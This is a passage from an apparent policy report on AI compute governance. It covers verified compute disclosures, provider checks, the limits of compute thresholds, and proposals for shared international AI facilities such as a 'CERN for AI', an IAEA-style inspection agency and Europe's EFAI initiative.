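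A measurement with a 6% error could distinguish a company that spends 66% on capability research from one that spends 20%, but the error could still conceal a lot of work. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could hide about 104,000 of them, which at 40% utilisation could perform about 10^26 training operations in a month.

Penalties would make false reports riskier, and executives who are liable for a report have a good reason to check what their staff are doing. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law, and later report them in financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties.

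The remote-access rule and the proposed disclosures put different people in charge:

| | Remote-access rule | Verified disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | Data centres outside the United States | Developers, or the clouds they rent from |
| Who decides? | The Bureau of Industry and Security | The developer, within any limit it has accepted or the law sets |
| What do they control, and by what rule? | Compute for companies based in China and certain other countries, above a threshold | The share of compute that goes to capability research, if there is a limit |
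| How do they settle conflicts? | The bureau reviews each licence application | The auditor investigates, and the company publishes what remains unresolved |
| What happens to those who break the rules? | They risk losing access to American chips | They are liable for false reports, if the law provides for it |

### Privacy and trade secrets

A government with records of everyone's computing could use them to watch journalists or political opponents. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of overreach and would limit detailed checks to companies whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Providers would keep most records private and release them only when the law required it. These safeguards are good if the reporting threshold is high, but weaker if regulators lower it to catch jobs split into smaller pieces, because they would then collect data on much smaller customers.

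The ledger for verified disclosures is more intrusive. It could contain conversations between people and chatbots, so letting auditors read it freely would create a privacy risk. Auditors could instead work on the company's premises with a random sample and names removed, though this would make it harder to follow a chain of suspicious jobs.

Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. A competitor who learned that a company had moved 100,000 processors to one training run could guess when its next model would appear. Published percentages reveal less, but competitors could still learn something from a sudden rise in research spending. Companies will therefore probably resist a fortnightly report more than an annual one, although an annual report could reveal a broken promise a year too late.

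### Providers that compete with their customers

Google rents processors to Anthropic and also competes with it. If Google could halt a customer's job on suspicion, it could delay a rival's model by several weeks and justify the delay as compliance. Heim and colleagues expect only limited effects on competition because the checks would apply to very few companies. That isn't very reassuring, since those companies are the ones that compete with the cloud companies' own laboratories.

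Separating compliance checks from punishment is a better safeguard. A provider could pass its evidence to a regulator, which would decide whether to stop the job and hear the customer's appeal. Only an emergency would justify the provider stopping the job before the regulator decides.

The proposal also applies to companies that use their own machines, so Google couldn't exempt DeepMind by calling DeepMind's work internal. But Google would then be checking itself, and no independent provider would have a record of the work, so outside auditors are most valuable in this case.

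### Customers who move abroad

Strict checks in one country may drive customers to another. Heim and colleagues consider this a serious risk and argue that the scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it. Foreign governments may also refuse to store their own data with American cloud providers that report to the US government. An agreement between countries would eventually need some form of international inspection, since each country would want proof that the others were carrying out the checks.

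For now, a developer that needs 100,000 processors can't easily move to a country with looser rules, because compute is scarce and most of it is in the United States.

The November rule also applies to advanced chips abroad if they are based on American technology. But Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as the new licence requirements made South-East Asia harder to use.

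### Does training compute still indicate capability?

Thresholds such as 10^25 operations assume that models trained with more compute are more capable and so more dangerous. Epoch AI considers this a reasonable approximation for when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of general data, then took 90–99% of all training compute. Developers now also make models more capable by training them on other models' output, generating artificial data and teaching them to reason after pre-training. Existing rules often don't count the compute these methods use.

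Better algorithms weaken the link further. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That number was the threshold for controlled models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the United States never enforced and formally repealed in November 2026. The rule would have missed these models, although the EU's lower threshold might still catch them.

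Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders have to guess how many chips a developer used and for how long. A provider with billing records would estimate more accurately, which supports using providers as a source of evidence even if the threshold is out of date.

Compute used after training matters as well. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. A model below a training threshold might therefore become dangerous when a customer runs it with a lot of compute. Training records wouldn't reveal this, but a provider could see that a customer was using thousands of processors for inference.

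Regulators can't solve the problem simply by moving the threshold. Suppose algorithms became three times as efficient each year. A capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and less than 10^25 after three, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering it. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator that wanted to focus on the few most capable models would have to raise the threshold.

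Compute is best used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. It is one of the few things an outsider can measure before a model exists, and it excludes the great majority of customers with little effort. Tests of the finished model can then determine which duties apply. Total research compute may also remain a useful measure for longer than the size of a single training run, because the experiments behind better algorithms need processors too. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a ledger of all a company's jobs would include those experiments.

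## Proposals for an internationally shared AI facility

Customers can avoid one country's rules on compute by moving to another, and few governments could pay for a leading cluster alone. Some researchers and politicians have therefore proposed that governments build a cluster together, or at least inspect each other's. They often call a joint facility a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have run jointly since 1954.

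### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for an international AI collaboration as large as CERN to one advocate, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted it to fund ambitious basic research, bring many disciplines together and share its results worldwide.

Other proposals call for a joint project to build advanced AI or make it safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes both kinds. Its AI Safety Project would recruit leading experts to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. The project would have its own engineers, a lot of compute, and access to companies' models by agreement. The paper's Frontier AI Collaborative would spread the benefits of advanced AI among countries. Ho and colleagues were unsure the Collaborative could work, because a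 technology powerful enough to affect international stability is also dangerous to distribute.

An "internationally shared AI facility" can also mean pooled compute for countries with little of their own. France's national AI commission recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025).

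Politicians use the term "CERN for AI" more loosely. In European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen calls the EU's plan for AI gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". But private consortia will control about two thirds of the computing time at these sites, whereas CERN has no private owners.

### How CERN works

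CERN had 25 member states in 2025. Each pays a share of the budget based on its national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. Every member has one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two thirds, and admitting a new member needs unanimity.

Suppose three countries ran an AI facility costing €6 billion a year under these rules, and their national incomes were €3 trillion, €2 trillion and €1 trillion. They would pay €3 billion, €2 billion and €1 billion. The two smaller countries could pass a budget that the largest opposed, even though the largest would pay half of it. At EuroHPC, by contrast, states vote on a machine's supplier in proportion to how much each pays for the machine.

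CERN allocates time on its accelerators by reviewing proposed experiments, not by how much each country pays. Groups of physicists, often from dozens of countries, submit proposals to a committee of scientists, which judges whether each experiment is worthwhile and feasible. The committee advises a research board, chaired by CERN's director-general, which approves experiments. The groups then raise most of the money for their detectors from their own funders. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

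### What depends on the subject being physics

Members can accept these rules partly because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value. A country that reads about the Higgs boson in a journal loses little by not having found it first. Members therefore have little reason to dispute who owns the results, and CERN can welcome physicists from rival countries. Politics still limits this cooperation. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024.

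An advanced AI model could be worth billions of euros and could help an army or a spy agency find weaknesses in an opponent's software. If the facility published the model, countries that had paid nothing would get it too, including hostile ones. Awarding compute on scientific merit would also be more contentious, since a panel that picked a project on drug design over one on car factories would be helping some members' industries more than others'. Basing contributions on income would transfer more easily to an AI facility than giving each member one vote might, because a large country would be less willing to lose a vote that affected its security.

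AI chips also age much faster than particle accelerators. CERN's largest accelerator started up in 2008, and CERN plans to keep upgrading and using it into the 2040s. AI chips last about four years on average, so an AI facility would have to ask its members to fund a new machine roughly once per parliamentary term.

### A European blueprint

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. It proposes an institution that would do basic research on trustworthy AI, train large models, develop applications and design hardware. The founders would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

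CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It says €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that price, €25 billion would pay for about 310,000 chips, roughly three times as many as OpenAI's site in Abilene had running in December 2025. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money at the start. Later, the institution could also earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare compute.

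Full members would pay substantially more than partial members. In return they would get votes and access to the most sensitive work, while partial members could use only less sensitive research and products. A board of national political representatives would set strategy but stay out of daily decisions. Companies could advise but not vote. Strategic decisions might need large majorities of both the full members and the founders, which would help prevent newcomers from changing the original mission. CFG leaves the threshold to negotiation.

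Programme directors would have wide freedom to spend money and compute on their projects. This method is borrowed from ARPA, the American defence research agency. Each director would first spend three months refining a plan and defending it before the institution's leaders and independent experts. Approved programmes would run for five to seven years. At least a quarter of compute and staff spending would go to basic research, to keep quick commercial projects from crowding it out.

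The Good Lobby, a non-profit that CFG asked to compare six legal models for the institution, preferred a joint undertaking like EuroHPC to a treaty organisation like CERN. A treaty organisation takes years to set up, whereas EuroHPC was operating ten months after its proposal. However, European auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 employees and struggled to recruit specialists. A laboratory competing with OpenAI for researchers would need much more freedom to set salaries.

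### An inspection agency

Governments could also leave the machines with their current owners and set up a body to inspect the facilities. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would do the same three jobs for the most advanced AI. It would start by comparing national safety tests and agreeing common standards, and only later send auditors into data centres.

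Auditors could do some checks remotely. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

To give countries a reason to join, Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A chip embargo could therefore be easier to enforce than a nuclear one. The embargo would have less effect on China, which has its own chip makers, or on the United States, whose companies design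 most of the chips.

Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that safety tests will produce the missing evidence about the danger, that training needs huge, visible machines, and that the IAEA is successful by most assessments. Of the 193 UN members, 178 belong to the IAEA.

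Belfield's reply about visible machines has become weaker since he wrote it in 2024. He assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Kaplan's account of recent progress suggests that algorithms have improved that much.

CFG's *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a milder body, an International Compute Governance Consortium supported by the G7 group of rich democracies and open to every country, including China. The consortium would keep a register of large clusters, their owners and their uses. Owners would also report who their customers were, much as in the provider checks described earlier. CFG hopes the register would prepare the way for an organisation that controls access to compute, but a country might refuse to register its clusters for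 that reason.

The table compares CERN with the two most developed alternatives.

| | CERN | CFG's European facility | Belfield's inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | CERN, and the research groups that build detectors | The institution, possibly with some hubs paid for by host countries | Companies and governments, as now |
| Who decides? | A council of member states, and a research board for experiments | A board of member states on strategy, and directors on daily work | National regulators, under common standards |
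| What do they share out, and by what rule? | Accelerator time, by scientific merit | Compute and money, for programmes that pass a trial period | Permission to import advanced chips, for countries with certified rules |
| How do they settle conflicts? | Through the council, then the International Court of Justice | By votes, with large majorities for strategic decisions | By negotiating standards and checking facts through inspections |
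| What happens to those who break the rules? | The council can end their membership | They can lose votes, then access, then membership | They lose access to chips |

### An alliance of states and companies

Belfield's other design is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out the largest training runs together. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded and gradually absorb the companies' separate projects. It would seek agreements with adversaries only after that. He argues that the partnership would be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than a race between companies or governments.

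Belfield's case rests partly on cost. If earlier trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 operations and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. He expected such a run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would exclude almost every company. But Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the largest companies may not need governments' money. They would then need another reason to give up their own projects, such as a legal requirement or access to government-grade security.

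A facility shared by an alliance would be easier to agree on than a worldwide one because the members already share intelligence and defence plans. But it would also give excluded countries a strong reason to build their own, so Belfield's hope that it would be "nonadversarial" seems optimistic. Sastry and colleagues list a joint megaproject among the possible uses of compute policy, but warn more generally that controlling compute can concentrate power.

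### Regional pools and digital embassies

Countries that can't afford these facilities have more modest options, such as financing and using AI compute together. Manifund, a site that funds small projects, lists a project to draft a legal framework for doing this. Its budget of $23,000, for two meetings of experts and a policy paper, suggests that this work is still at an early stage.

Another option is a digital embassy, in which one country keeps its data in another under agreed legal protection. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, so that copies of its most important government databases would survive an attack at home. Luxembourg treats the premises much like a real embassy and can't search them without Estonia's permission.

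In January 2026 the World Economic Forum announced an effort to draft a global framework for digital embassies. Li, who works for the Forum, and Mueller, a consultant, note in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026) that AI complicates these embassies because governments now have to protect data while a foreign machine processes it, as well as in storage. They want agreements to specify which law applies in a conflict, who can enter the building, how audits work and how a country can leave.

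Suppose a small country wants to train a model on its hospital records and rents 1,000 processors in a neighbour's data centre. A digital embassy could legally protect the records from seizure by the neighbour's police, and encryption could stop the data centre's staff from reading them. Neither would keep the processors running if the neighbour needed the electricity for its own citizens. Unlike a backup database, which can sit untouched for years, a computing cluster depends on its host continuously.

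### Host countries and their laws

Every shared facility gives its host extra power, because the host controls the roads, the electricity and the police. The host also gets most of the construction work and local jobs. CFG therefore suggests that host countries might pay more. Its proposal would keep sensitive research at one central site and spread the rest among partner institutions and several computing hubs, so that more countries benefit.

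CERN has agreements with Switzerland and France that protect its premises and let it run its own affairs. An AI facility could sign similar agreements, but it would still depend on countries other than its hosts. Its chips would almost certainly use American technology. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, a facility that gave Chinese companies a large amount of compute would need an American licence, however its members voted. A worldwide "CERN for AI" would therefore need the US government's consent, even if it were based in Geneva.

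### Who may use the models

CFG would at first openly release most of the models it trains, so that small companies could build on them. If a model was too dangerous for open release, CFG would license the weights to trusted companies in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers send them requests.

These stages are sensible, but each one gives members something new to argue about. Open release treats everyone equally, but licensing means choosing companies, and a member whose national champion is turned down will suspect favouritism. If the facility runs the model itself, it has to ration computing time between its researchers and its members' industries, as Google does between DeepMind and its cloud customers.

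### When a member leaves

CERN's members commit to paying for at least seven years and can then withdraw. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. CERN didn't need to recover anything from Spain when it left, because the results were already public.

An AI facility could settle finances with a departing member fairly easily. Suppose five countries pay equally for €5 billion of chips that last four years, and one country leaves after two. The chips have lost half their value by then, so the departing country's share of the remaining value is €500 million. The members could agree in advance that a departing country forfeits its share, or that the others repay it over several years.

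Knowledge is harder to take back, because a country that has a copy of a model's weights can keep it, and its researchers will remember the methods. CFG lists unauthorised technology transfer among the grounds for expulsion, but expulsion would not undo the transfer. Keeping the weights on the facility's own machines and giving members access only through requests would be a stronger protection. Members might reasonably object that they could suddenly lose access to a model they had paid for.

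The inspection agency also faces the problem of members leaving. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A country that left a chip agreement would keep the chips it had already imported, but unlike plutonium, they would be out of date within a few years. A chip embargo would therefore put more pressure on the country over time.

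### One site or several

Supporters of a single facility argue that guarding one site well is easier than guarding many. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its model to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single facility would be safer even if thieves concentrated on it and tripled its risk to 30%.

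But this works only if the companies stop training such models. If they continue training them and the shared facility becomes a sixth target with the same 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft rises to 47%. Belfield's alliance would eventually absorb the other projects, whereas CFG's institution would operate alongside American companies.

Using several sites limits the damage from physical attacks and accidents. A fire, a missile or a failed power line could stop all the work at a single facility, but only a fifth of it if the work were split equally among five sites. Keeping copies of the weights elsewhere would protect the models from being lost, but each additional copy could be stolen. CFG's compromise of one secure centre and several ordinary hubs limits both risks, but slows training for any job that has to use more than one hub.

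The *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (2025), which comes from CERN's own research community, recommends that European physicists compare a large central GPU facility with federated and mixed systems, and draw up detailed plans for both before choosing.

### What European governments had committed by December 2026

On 2 December 2026, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists them as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. They will combine public compute with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory is non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Benchmark.pl's *Europa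 chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that an advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS.

EFAI probably grew out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit laboratory. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed that plan but warned about espionage and slow decisions by consensus. It expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* now reports that operations are due to start in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of over €1 billion. That is about 3% of what CFG thought a "CERN for AI" would need in its first three years.

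The public compute may matter more than the private funding. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year, though AI agents write the site's articles and nobody checks them before publication. If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Renting them at $4.89 per GPU-hour would cost about $490 million a year, far more than the €160 million a year from private partners.

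If those GPUs were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 training operations in a year. That is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, so EFAI could in principle train one model on that scale each year, but it would then have little compute left for the experiments needed to make the model good. The laboratory says it is interested in new designs, such as models of the physical world, which suit its budget better than copying the American companies would.

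The EU has put more money into buildings and chips than into joint research. Its seven planned gigafactories would more than double the computing power of its existing AI centres, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Pataki, who worked on CFG's blueprint, told Science|Business that gigafactories were the right vehicle for a "CERN for AI" because researchers need large amounts of compute to explore several approaches at once. The EU is also setting up RAISE, a virtual institute that will develop gradually through 2034 and coordinate AI research among universities, public bodies and companies (CADE, *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*).

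Europe is building the parts of a "CERN for AI" separately, with chips in the gigafactories, researchers at EFAI and coordination through RAISE. EFAI's researchers will benefit most if their governments guarantee them computing time at the gigafactories before the consortia sell it.
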